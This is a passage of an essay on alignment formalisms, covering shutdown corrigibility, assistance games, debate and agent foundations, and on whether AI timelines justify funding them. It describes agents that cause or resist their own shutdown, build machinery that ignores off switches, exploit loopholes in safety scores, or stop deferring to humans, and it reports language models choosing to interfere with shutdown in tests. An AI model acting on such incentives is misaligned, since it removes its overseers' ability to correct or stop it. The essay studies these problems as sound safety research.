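Nobody has counted how often alignment formalisms recover after being judged failures, but the field is small enough to trace some of them individually. Researchers returned to four of the five formalisms below within about ten years. The later work answered the main objection only for debate, and it needed an extra assumption. These five are cases that people still discuss, so they are selected on the outcome and cannot provide a base rate.

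### Utility indifference

The corrigibility report contained both a proposal and a verdict on it. In the simplest version of the shutdown model, a fixed reward for shutting down balances the value of working, but the balance does not last. An agent that starts out indifferent to the button and then wins a lottery has a new reason to keep running. Soares and colleagues therefore examined utility indifference, a technique that their co-author Stuart Armstrong had proposed in 2010, in which the reward for shutting down adjusts itself. If *U*ₙ scores ordinary work, *U*ₛ scores shutting down and *a* is the agent's first action, the agent receives *U*ₛ plus a correction *f* after a press:

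$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};\,a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};\,a]$$

The correction replaces the utility the agent expects from shutting down with the utility it would have expected from working. The agent will then give up nothing just to change the chance that someone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent chooses its first action as if it believed nobody would ever press the button.

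That belief leads the agent to arrange its own shutdown whenever it gets bad news, which breaks the condition that it must not cause a press. Suppose its work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. It can instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm.

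The second failure concerns the machines the agent builds. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machinery obey shutdown commands takes one unit of work. If the agent skips this step and someone presses the button, the machinery keeps running and causes a disaster, which *U*ₛ scores at −1,000 instead of 0. But the correction rises by 1,001, which offsets the disaster's penalty and adds the unit of work saved. The agent therefore skips the step, however bad the disaster would be.

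Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem. The machinery problem seemed harder, because the technique is designed to provide the compensation that causes it. They called the problem itself "wide-open" and concluded that perhaps no simple combination of the two utility functions would work, and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

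Within five years, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presented agents that it claimed met all five conditions, and a sixth, under stated assumptions. It also described an agent that provably satisfies every condition but is still less corrigible than its designers would like. According to *Absolutist AI* (2023), corrigibility research had nonetheless reached "something of an impasse", because balancing the agent's indifference was nearly impossible and simply stipulating it caused problems.

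In 2023, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's *Human Control* worked out the conditions under which utility indifference succeeds. These include that the agent's ordinary work leaves the human informed enough to know when to shut it down, and that the agent can still obey regardless of what it did earlier. An agent that has already built machinery that prevents it from obeying violates the second condition, and utility indifference does nothing to discourage it from building such machinery. This objection was raised in 2015, and the 2023 paper made it exact but did not resolve it.

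### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley took up the suggestion to abandon utility maximisation. The theorems that predict trouble with shutdown, including his own, assume that the agent has complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) proposed training agents that lack any preference between being shut down early and late, but have ordinary preferences among outcomes in which they run for the same length of time.

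Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose an agent can collect one or two coins in a short run, or three in a long one. If it were indifferent between one coin in a short run and three in a long run, it would have to prefer two coins in a short run to three in a long run, because it prefers two coins to one. An agent with a gap in its preferences also prefers two coins to one when the runs are equally long, but it has no preference between either short run and the long one. No single numerical score can represent these preferences, so theorems about agents that maximise such a score do not apply to it.

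Thornley and colleagues count a lack of preference as choosing at random, and they train for it by changing the reward. The agent repeats the same small task many times without remembering earlier attempts. On attempt *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

Here *λ* is a number between 0 and 1, *n* is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length. If *λ* = 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent chose the short run on its first two attempts, then on the third attempt it earns 0.9 times the basic reward for another short run and 1.11 times for a long one. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent cannot remember its last choice, so the best it can do is choose each length half the time and collect as much as it can.

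The first experiments used very simple agents, each in a single grid containing coins and a button that delayed shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved to neural networks and tested them on unfamiliar grids. They scored "neutrality" from 0 (always choosing the same run length) to 1 (an even split between two lengths). Agents trained in the usual way scored 0, and those trained with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the algorithm. They also scored "usefulness", the share of the available coins an agent collects given the length of its run. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.74, and the others scored 0.67 and 0.64. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the new agents' randomness kept them from memorising their training grids.

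Choosing at random is not enough for safety, because an agent that tosses a coin over whether to resist shutdown will sometimes resist. The argument for safety depends on how the agent acts when the outcome is uncertain. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, such an agent never gives anything up to change the odds of a shorter or longer run. *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, in an expanded account of the experiments, tests this on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

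In one test question, the model is writing a speech and has a 60 per cent chance of being shut down early, in which case the speech will score 4, and a 40 per cent chance of being shut down late, in which case it will score 9. The model can spend effort to cut the chance of an early shutdown to 30 per cent, but the speech will then score 3 or 8. Interfering raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5 but lowers the score for each length of run, so a neutral model declines. Interfering was Qwen's most likely answer to 59 per cent of such questions before training and 1 per cent afterwards. The average probability it gave to interfering fell less, from 0.62 to 0.30, so a model that sampled its answers would still interfere about three times in ten. These were also multiple-choice questions about imagined tasks, and a model's answers to them are much easier to control than an agent acting on its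 own.

Thorstad objects to how much neutral agents give up. In his example a run lasts two steps, and pressing the button adds three more, enough to collect every coin. An ordinary agent always presses, while a neutral one presses only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. The loss therefore has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues define usefulness relative to the length of the run for this reason, and they argue that neutral agents can still be useful outside such grids, where nothing is certain. But the half point lost on the speech is a consequence of the safety property, because an agent that gave up resources for extra time whenever this raised its expected score would be giving up resources to avoid shutdown.

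### Ranked goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims to satisfy all five conditions while keeping numerical scores. His agent has five scores, which reward it, in order of importance, for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The gaps between their weights are large enough that the other four together can never outweigh the first.

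To see how the gaps work, suppose the weights are 1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01, and the task score runs from −10 to 10. Waiting scores 1 on the first goal and acting without approval scores −1, so waiting gains 2. Lying rather than telling the truth loses 1.2, the worst irreversible effect loses 0.5, and the full range of the task score adds up to 0.2. These total 1.9, so waiting is better even if it gives the worst result on those three goals and acting gives the best.

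The one-round theorem is sound, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the agent waits because waiting earns it the highest reward. The harder theorem covers many rounds and includes agents that build other agents, each of which must inherit the same five goals. In the July 2025 version, this theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2*Bγ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor (how much the agent values the next round relative to this one) and *B* is at least the sum of the four safety weights. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and *B* is more than four times that weight, so the requirement can hold only if *γ* is below one ninth. This is very restrictive, because designers of agents that plan ahead usually choose a value close to 1.

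Nayebi revised the paper in November 2025, describing it as the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", and presented it at a workshop on machine ethics in January 2026. The main text of the first version contains no experiments. He regards the remaining difficulty as an ordinary machine learning problem of teaching a system to accurately score properties such as deference and truthfulness.

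Soares and colleagues objected to a similar approach in 2015. They wrote that an agent penalized for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button still has a reason to look for kinds of manipulation that the designers' definition misses. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Nayebi's ranking improves on a simple penalty because it removes the incentive to trade safety for task reward. But it does not help if the learned score for truthfulness has a loophole, because the agent loses nothing by exploiting it.

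Claimed solutions to the five conditions have thus existed since 2019, but there is no agreement that their assumptions are acceptable or that meeting the conditions would be enough. Researchers still use the problem as a reference point. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, converts records of an agent's behaviour into shutdown tests and cites both the 2015 report and Thornley's work. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post defending MIRI's pessimism, treats the problem as unsolved.

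### Assistance games

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed a different starting point, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now often call an assistance game. A human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it, so the robot has to learn the goal from what the human does. The four researchers also applied the idea to shutdown in their off-switch game.

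The main objection predates the formalism. Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that an agent uncertain about its goal would not be correctable if its designers had made a mistake in specifying how it should resolve that uncertainty. Their example is an agent told to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

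*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), by Ryan Carey, formalized the objection with examples in which an error in the robot's possible goals removes its reason to obey. Carey also tried adding utility indifference. In a naive version, shutting down gives the robot the same reward it would have expected on reaching the point where someone can press the button. The robot can still gain by avoiding that point or by turning itself into an agent with no button.

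Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI raised a related problem, which he called fully updated deference. Once a robot has learned everything it can from people, asking them again has no value to it. Suppose the human misjudges the earlier robot's plan, which is worth either +10 or −10, 5 per cent of the time. If the robot thinks both values equally likely, waiting is worth 4.5 and acting is worth 0. If it is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, waiting is worth 9.4 and acting is worth 9.8. Above 95 per cent, it trusts its own judgement more than the human's, so it acts. Acting is right if the robot's confidence is justified, but if the designers left the true goal out of the possibilities it considers, it will be confident and wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends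 on only five statistics.

For years researchers solved assistance games only in tiny examples, partly because the robot has to plan while considering every goal the human might have. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, introduced AssistanceZero, which extends the method behind the chess program AlphaZero. The assistant plans using a neural network's predictions of the human's actions and the rewards. They tested it in Minecraft, a building game, where it helps a person build one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures without being told which. It did better than assistants trained by standard reinforcement learning or by imitating people, and in a study with human players it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed.

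This answered the complaint that assistance games were intractable, at least for a task of that kind. It did not address the objection about deference, because a Minecraft assistant that guesses the wrong house does no harm and has no shutdown to resist. Meanwhile, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, in which every act comes with an instruction to shut down or not. One of its conditions is that preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the acts. This looks like a strong assumption, since people usually want a machine off because of what it is doing.

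Critics still disagree about how much alignment the approach takes for granted. Thornley and colleagues say that building a robot whose goal is to satisfy its user seems to require a solution to the alignment problem already, and *Corrigibility Transformation* makes the same complaint. Thorstad thinks much less is needed, because a request to shut down is a credible sign that something may go badly wrong, and an agent with even moderate concern for human preferences would take it seriously. He compares such an agent to a dog that does not always obey him but drops something foul from its mouch when told to. His argument works for an agent that cares somewhat about the right things, but an agent may learn nothing from a request to stop if its designers have misdescribed those things, as in Carey's examples.

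### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human decides who won. The researchers hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. Each debater can break its opponent's claim into parts and challenge the weakest, so the human needs to check only one small step at the end. Irving and colleagues proved that in an idealised version with perfect play, a judge who can check only easy problems could settle a far larger class of questions by judging a debate than by reading a single argument.

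In December 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano, who wanted debate to succeed, described the obfuscated-arguments problem, which they had met in experiments with human debaters. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with a hundred steps, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. If it attacks a step at random, it has a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw. To the judge, this looks just like a weak attack on a long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate, in the form then known, could reward the wrong side. The 2018 proof was still valid, because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would be able to find the flaw.

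In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced a debate protocol that reduced the computation the honest debater needs to a manageable amount, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power. This made the theory more realistic but did not deal with arguments whose flaw the honest debater cannot find.

In 2025 the same three researchers published prover-estimator debate, a protocol aimed at that problem. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into steps. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each step is true, without having to say which one is wrong. The prover then has to show that a particular estimate is off. In the example, an honest estimator can give each of the hundred steps a 99 per cent chance of being true. If errors in different steps are independent, the whole argument then has only a 37 per cent chance of being sound. A dishonest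 prover that does not know where the flaw is cannot easily show that any single estimate is too low.

The proof requires stability, which means roughly that small errors in the estimates must not change the answer. The hundred-step argument is unstable, because the difference between 99 and 100 per cent at each step decides the outcome. An honest prover with a long, unstable argument could therefore lose unless it found a stable one. Nobody has shown that stable arguments exist for most of the questions people would want to ask a powerful AI. Human judges also make systematic mistakes that the theorems do not remove. Nayebi proves that no current protocol of this family can certify that an arbitrary agent will never misbehave, because that would solve the halting problem, the question of whether any given program ever stops. Checking an agent over a limited period remains feasible.

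### Reflective oracles and logical induction

The other two formalisms come from agent foundations, and critics never refuted either one. MIRI began moving its main effort elsewhere in 2017, and few people outside MIRI took up the formalisms.

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, address a paradox about agents that predict one another. If an oracle reports whether a program's chance of printing 1 is greater than one half, a program could query it about itself and do the opposite, so any definite answer would be false. A reflective oracle may answer at random when the chance is exactly one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, which is consistent. Agents with such an oracle can reason about opponents as capable as themselves, and when they play a game their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which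 no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

No computer can implement the oracle exactly. Ten years later Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, many of them at Google, developed a theory of agents that predict their own actions as part of the world they live in. They reportedly used reflective oracles to let idealised versions of these agents predict one another consistently. This is the closest of the five to a real awakening, since new researchers found a use for an old construction. But they used it for a theory of learning among many agents. Their work does not show that the construction makes any system safer, and their idealised agents cannot be run either.

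Logical induction was probably MIRI's best-known mathematical result. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published it in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Someone who has not calculated a distant digit of pi might reasonably put the chance that it is a 7 at 10 per cent, but ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Garrabrant and his colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A contract on a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and the prices are good if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking a limited amount. They proved that an algorithm with this property exists and that its beliefs improve in many ways over time.

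Nobody has found a mistake in the logical induction theorem. The algorithm is much too slow to use, and the theorem gives no limit on how long it takes to produce good probabilities on any particular question. The clearest later use is a 2023 paper on bounded inductive rationality by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, which extends the idea from beliefs to decisions. Demski was a member of MIRI's agent foundations team, so the work continued inside the original circle. Nothing comparable to AssistanceZero or the debate theorems has followed. Logical induction is in the same position as any correct but unused mathematics paper, and we cannot tell from its first ten years whether a use will turn up.

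### MIRI's verdict on its unpublished research

Anyone can reopen the five formalisms because the mathematics is in print. MIRI began other research directions in 2017 and kept them mostly private. In December 2020 it said that this work had largely failed, meaning that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to make it MIRI's main effort. They were not giving up on agent foundations, which a smaller group continued.

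MIRI deserves credit for publishing such a verdict on its own programme, and the people who reached it knew the work better than anyone. But outsiders cannot check their reasons or do for this research what Polchinski did for Romans. If MIRI was wrong about some part of it, only people who were there, or someone who has the same idea independently, could find the mistake. Secrecy also kept other researchers from learning which approaches to avoid.

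### How long the gaps were

The table gives the time from each judgement to the later results, or from MIRI's change of direction in 2017 where no critic published a judgement.

| Formalism | Judgement | Later results | Gap | What still stands against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference (2010) | 2014, by Soares and colleagues | Claim to meet all five conditions (2019), incomplete preferences (2024), ranked goals (2025) | 5, 10 and 11 years | The agent has no reason to build successors that obey |
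| Assistance games (2016) | 2017, by Carey | AssistanceZero (2025) | 8 years | A robot confident in the wrong goal stops deferring |
| Debate (2018) | 2020, by Barnes and Christiano | Theorems of 2023 and 2025 | 3 and 5 years | The theorem covers only stable arguments, and human judges make mistakes |
| Reflective oracles (2015) | None published | Work on embedded prediction (2025) | 8 years | No computer can run them |
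| Logical induction (2016) | None published | No clear revival | 9 years so far | Far too slow to use |
| MIRI's private research (2017) | 2020, by MIRI | None visible | 6 years so far | Outsiders cannot assess it |

The gaps are short compared with Mendel's thirty-four years, but they could hardly be longer, because the oldest of these verdicts dates from 2014. It is too early to know whether any alignment formalism will revive after thirty years.

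Work also continued during the gaps. Papers on the shutdown problem appeared in 2017, 2019 and 2023, and Irving worked on debate throughout. The inventors of debate and assistance games revived them. Outsiders revived the other two of the four revived formalisms, with Thornley and Nayebi taking up the shutdown problem and Meulemans and colleagues taking up reflective oracles. Persistence by a few people explains about as much of this record as rediscovery does, which is a reason to worry more about losing the last specialists in a subject than about a low citation count.

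The amount of work behind a gap also matters. Over the decade to 2021, MIRI had only about four publicly active researchers in agent foundations at a time, or some forty person-years of work. If a solution takes 150 person-years on average, as in the earlier calculation, forty person-years without one lower the probability that it exists only from 10 per cent to 7.8 per cent. Even that drop may be too large, because the calculation assumes that the researchers were working on the right problem.

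Later work vindicates a formalism only if it answers the objection that counted against it, and it seldom did in these cases. Debate comes closest. Its critics identified a specific way it could fail, and five years later a theorem ruled out that failure for a defined class of arguments. Work on assistance games overcame an objection about scale, but not the safety objection that Carey and MIRI had raised. Utility indifference is still unsatisfactory for the reason Soares and colleagues gave in 2014, and researchers made progress on the shutdown problem by replacing it. As with the perceptron, the judgment against the particular method has held, while researchers have found better methods for the same problem.

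## The dispute over waiting when powerful AI may be near

Five years passed between a published objection to debate and a theorem that answered it, and eight years passed between an objection to assistance games and a working assistant. Both waits are short by the standards of the history of science. But some forecasters expect AI to take over much of its own development within two to four years, and anyone who agrees with them has a reason to drop agent foundations even if they find no fault in it.

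### Too little time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, once the best-known advocate of agent foundations, later concluded that too little time remained for it to have much effect. In January 2024 MIRI called it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, and aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares think that people should not attempt technical alignment at all at their current level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, for instance by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave the problem to the smarter people who result.

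Lack of time does not fully explain why MIRI parted with its agent foundations team. In the comments on a newsletter from MIRI (2024), a reader asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would stop sponsoring work on problems that a pause would give people time to solve. A staff member replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though he personally thought it did more good than harm.

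Defenders of mathematical work respond to the argument that time is short by saying that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive. They add that the claim that alignment needs a full technical solution within years assumes that regulation will fail. They also correctly point out that a short deadline makes every approach less likely to succeed. But a short deadline hurts theory more than most approaches, because an experiment on a current model can produce something useful in months.

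Their argument about later systems is stronger. If regulation, limited deployment and human oversight keep the first human-level systems in check for a decade or two, theorists would have until far more capable systems arrive to finish their work. The same stopgaps may fail against those later systems. But theorists cannot ensure that the stopgaps will work on the first ones.

Defenders also argued in 2023 that language model safety research was no longer short of money, and that people suited to mathematics might contribute less there. On that view, moving a theorist to experimental work gains little. Lisa Thiergart, a dissenter within MIRI, saw an earlier use for theory. In a note on the 2024 strategy, she argued that MIRI should keep a substantial research effort and use its experience in agent foundations to develop frameworks for safety standards.

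A reader of the January announcement thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades searching for the ether, the medium supposed to carry light. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the ideas of special relativity, but Einstein took the final step.

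The point about numbers is sound, but the comparison with physics relies on a case chosen because of how it turned out. It also gives little reassurance to someone who expects powerful AI in ten years, because the search for the ether lasted longer than that.

### Theory without experiments

Some critics doubt that more time would help. The anonymous commenter who challenged Alex_Altair in 2025 argued that people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly check them against reality. The commenter's reasoning was that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, vastly more look similar but miss what matters, and people need data to tell them apart.

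Altair had written that he could not experiment on powerful agents because they do not exist, and that creating one to study would be fatally dangerous. The commenter replied that people and current AI models are agents already available to study. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first powerful AI, which may be just as messy. Another commenter compared the field to string theory, which physicists also cannot test directly.

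Altair's original post distinguishes agent foundations from both ordinary science and ordinary mathematics. Scientists usually observe something and look for the laws behind it, but AI researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the rules of the learning algorithms, and want to predict the resulting behaviour. Mathematicians may study any axioms that seem interesting, whereas Altair needs axioms that fit real agents. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents but have not yet understood it.

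Altair takes computer science as a model. People designed programming languages that could express any computation before anyone had built a computer that could run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before quantum computers existed.

The analogy shows that theory can precede its subject, but it doesn't show that this is possible for agency. Computation may be unusually easy to capture in mathematics. Altair also described Turing as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Commenters objected that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a question in pure mathematics, and Altair admitted that he was not very confident in his account. A sympathetic reader thought that agents might be more like complex systems, whose behaviour often has to be simulated because no theorem predicts it.

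Altair said that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he is trying to develop a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

Another commenter, Cole Wyeth, gave an example of such a prediction. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. After 010101 it predicts a 0, because a program that keeps alternating the digits is shorter than one that stops after six digits. Wyeth predicted that language models would approximate this method reasonably well without extra training, and reported that they apparently do. He called the connection very loose, but such evidence could still count against a verdict of "irrelevant" if the theory predicted something that simpler accounts of language models did not.

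Critics have suggested similar tests for the field's own results, such as checking whether a language model's probabilities improve in the way logical induction describes. This would also help address the complaint that the frameworks predate the systems they are meant to describe. A theory that covers all agents should not need replacing when engineers change their methods, just as Turing's theorems still held when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. But supporting a claim of that generality requires at least one successful application to a real agent.

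Theorists partly answer this by arguing that language models may not be the last kind of AI. A system capable of research might design a successor that works differently, leaving a theory fitted closely to today's models out of date. Current models could still be informative, since later designs will probably develop from them.

The anonymous commenter had quoted the researcher Richard Ngo, who once warned against treating intelligence like physics. Ngo replied in the discussion that he had changed his position dramatically and now held something very close to the view he had criticised. His reversal shows how unsettled even informed opinion on this question remains, though it is not evidence that the theorists are right.

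### Why researchers leave hard problems

A shortage of results might also reflect who stays in the field. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most people in the field work on problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not those problems matter.

He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when its sensors may be giving a false picture. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces some small results and keeps his funding. Neither makes a mistake, but after many such decisions most of the researchers left in the field are like Bob.

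Wentworth adds that newcomers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to begin, and return to an easier version. They justify this afterwards, perhaps by saying that the easier version is useful progress or that future AI will handle the rest. He blames recruitment from university clubs, which attract capable students who lack the technical background. He would instead recruit people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and put them in a community mostly separate from the present one.

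If Wentworth is right, the small number of people working on formalisms is weak evidence about their merit. His account resembles Zollman's simulations, in which sensible individual choices can leave the better option untested. He admits that, on his model, the easy problems could be the right ones to work on. His essay assumes they are not and leaves the argument for this to other posts.

His example also fits poorly with the record of formalisms. He has Bob work on debate, but debate researchers came closer than those behind any other formalism to answering their critics. Theorists can also choose problems because they are easy, since a toy model is much easier to study than a trained network. Selection explains why a hard problem may be neglected, but not which hard problems deserve attention.

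### Work that cannot be shared out

Soares distinguishes parallel work, which many people can do at the same time, from serial work, in which each step depends on the one before. More people can shorten the wait only if some of the work is parallel.

In his example, aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of them divide into five-year pieces that 180 people could do at once. The other hundred form four pieces, each of which takes 25 years however many people are available. If powerful AI is 26 years away, the project has one year to spare. If it is 24 years away, the project fails, even if researchers have finished all 900 person-years of parallel work.

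Soares thinks that studying the behaviour of current systems can mostly be divided among many people working at once, but that finding the right concepts mostly has to happen in sequence. He argues that a generation sometimes has to learn a flawed framework before any of its members can see how to replace it. He therefore doubts that a rush of talent after the first human-level AI would help much, because he expects only a handful of years to be left by then.

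Some scientific ideas have had to wait for a later discovery, as Romans's theory did for D-branes. A larger search might have found others sooner, such as backpropagation.

Soares's distinction is a reason to start theoretical work early and avoid interrupting it, but it can also be a reason to give up. If the remaining steps take 25 years and powerful AI arrives in ten, funding agent foundations will not produce a solution in time. Soares invented his numbers to illustrate the point, and nobody knows how much of the work on the shutdown problem must be done in sequence. He thought this kind of research deserved far more effort, but was too pessimistic about it to want humanity to depend on it.

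### Putting dates on "near"

Forecasts made in 2026 span more than twenty years, partly because they concern different events. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead give medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an automated coder, meaning an AI that could do all the coding at a leading AI company. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

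In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. In late 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when AI would reach general human ability. Their median answer was nine years, also about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a much later date. Its median expert gave 2050 for general AI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Under the report's demanding definition, the AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

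These dates only approximate the deadline for a formalism. The early ones may be too soon, because an automated coder is not in itself a threat to humanity, and 2050 may be too late, because a system could be dangerous well before it surpassed professionals in every office job.

The earlier calculation about silence can turn these dates into chances. It began with a 10 per cent chance that an idea was sound, or that a formal problem had a solution. After ten years without success, and with a mean wait of 15 years, 5.4 per cent was left. The chance of success within another *d* years is then

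$$0.054\times\left(1-e^{-d/15}\right)$$

If a problem takes 150 person-years on average, ten people working on it full-time would solve it in 15 years on average. The table also shows results for two and thirty people.

| Deadline | Years from late 2026 | Two people | Ten people | Thirty people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Mid-2030 | 4 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Late 2032 | 6 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
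| 2050 | 24 | 1.5% | 4.3% | 5.4% |

With ten people, the chance of success by 2050 is about six times the chance by mid-2028. Two funders who agree about a formalism could therefore disagree about funding it because they expect powerful AI at different times. Someone who thinks powerful AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2050 should use the average of the two chances, 2.8 per cent, and about three-quarters of that comes from the later date. So the case for working on formalisms depends mainly on the possibility that powerful AI will come late.

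Halting AI development would have the same effect. Ten more years after 2030 would raise the chance for ten people from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent. At least in this calculation, MIRI's campaign for a halt and the research it stopped sponsoring therefore support each other.

The figures for thirty people are probably too high. The formula counts every person-year equally, so twelve people working for four years do as well as two people working for 24. If much of the work must be done in sequence, the twelve would do worse. If the missing step takes five years from start to finish, nobody will complete it by 2030, whatever the budget.

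The 10 per cent and the 150 person-years are assumptions, so none of the percentages is a measurement. Whether a 1.3 per cent chance justifies employing ten people depends on how much a solution would be worth and what else those people could do.

### Could AI shorten the wait?

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model it had not made public. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The release includes a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

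OpenAI says the results without a formal proof could contain errors. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) that the Hodge proof did not follow the standard procedure. Mathematicians have had only days to examine the collection, so the proofs Lean has checked deserve much more confidence than the others.

A model of this kind could help with a formal problem that already has an exact statement, such as the shutdown problem. Researchers could ask it for a construction that meets all five conditions under stated assumptions, or for a proof that none exists. Lean would reject a faulty proof, so researchers would not need to trust the model, which may itself be the kind of system that people are trying to control.

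Lean cannot check whether researchers have specified the right conditions. One agent described in 2019 provably met every condition on its designers' list, and a computer would have accepted the proof, but the agent was still less corrigible than they wanted. Altair is still looking for the right mathematical objects, so there is no theorem yet for a machine to prove. AI mathematics could therefore soon overturn some verdicts that a formalism is intractable, while doing little to change verdicts that one is irrelevant.

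The automated alignment research published in August 2026 understandably dealt with measurable failures and did not attempt formalisms. An AI agent can try many fixes and keep whichever improves a score, but no score exists for whether a definition captures what people mean by accepting correction.

A large number of AI researchers may also be less useful than it sounds. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that two teams producing the same idea are worth no more than one. Extra researchers speed progress only if somebody can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. The tools available at any given time also limit how many researchers can contribute.

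Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. Its productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many engineers work on it, because they have to find, make and test improvements one after another. Copies of a single AI model also tend to share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell's argument covers technology in general, and especially AI research, so the limits he describes could also slow the development of AI and give theorists more time. Theory might escape some of these limits, because a proof does not have to wait for a training run to finish. An AI that reasons faster than a person could shorten a chain of mathematical steps even if adding more copies of it could not.

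Even a short period of such help could matter. If ten people work until 2030 and AI makes them ten times as productive in the last of the four years, the four years count as thirteen, and the chance of success rises from 1.3 to 3.1 per cent. One commenter on the departure of MIRI's team used this argument for keeping the research going, so that it would be ready if such a period came.

The same systems would also speed up the development of more capable AI. A defender of mathematical safety work expected general AI to help safety theory no more than it helped capabilities, so they thought the net effect would be harmful. If both speed up equally, the theory will be no further along when powerful AI arrives.

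### Three levels of support

A funder who doubts a formalism has options between full support and none.

Active funding means paying perhaps ten or more people to look for a solution. It suits a problem with a clear statement and a new line of attack. The main drawback is that these people could have done other work, including safety research that might produce results before 2030. This drawback is smaller if they are poorly suited to that research, as some defenders claim, and larger if the formalism would draw capable people away from a small field.

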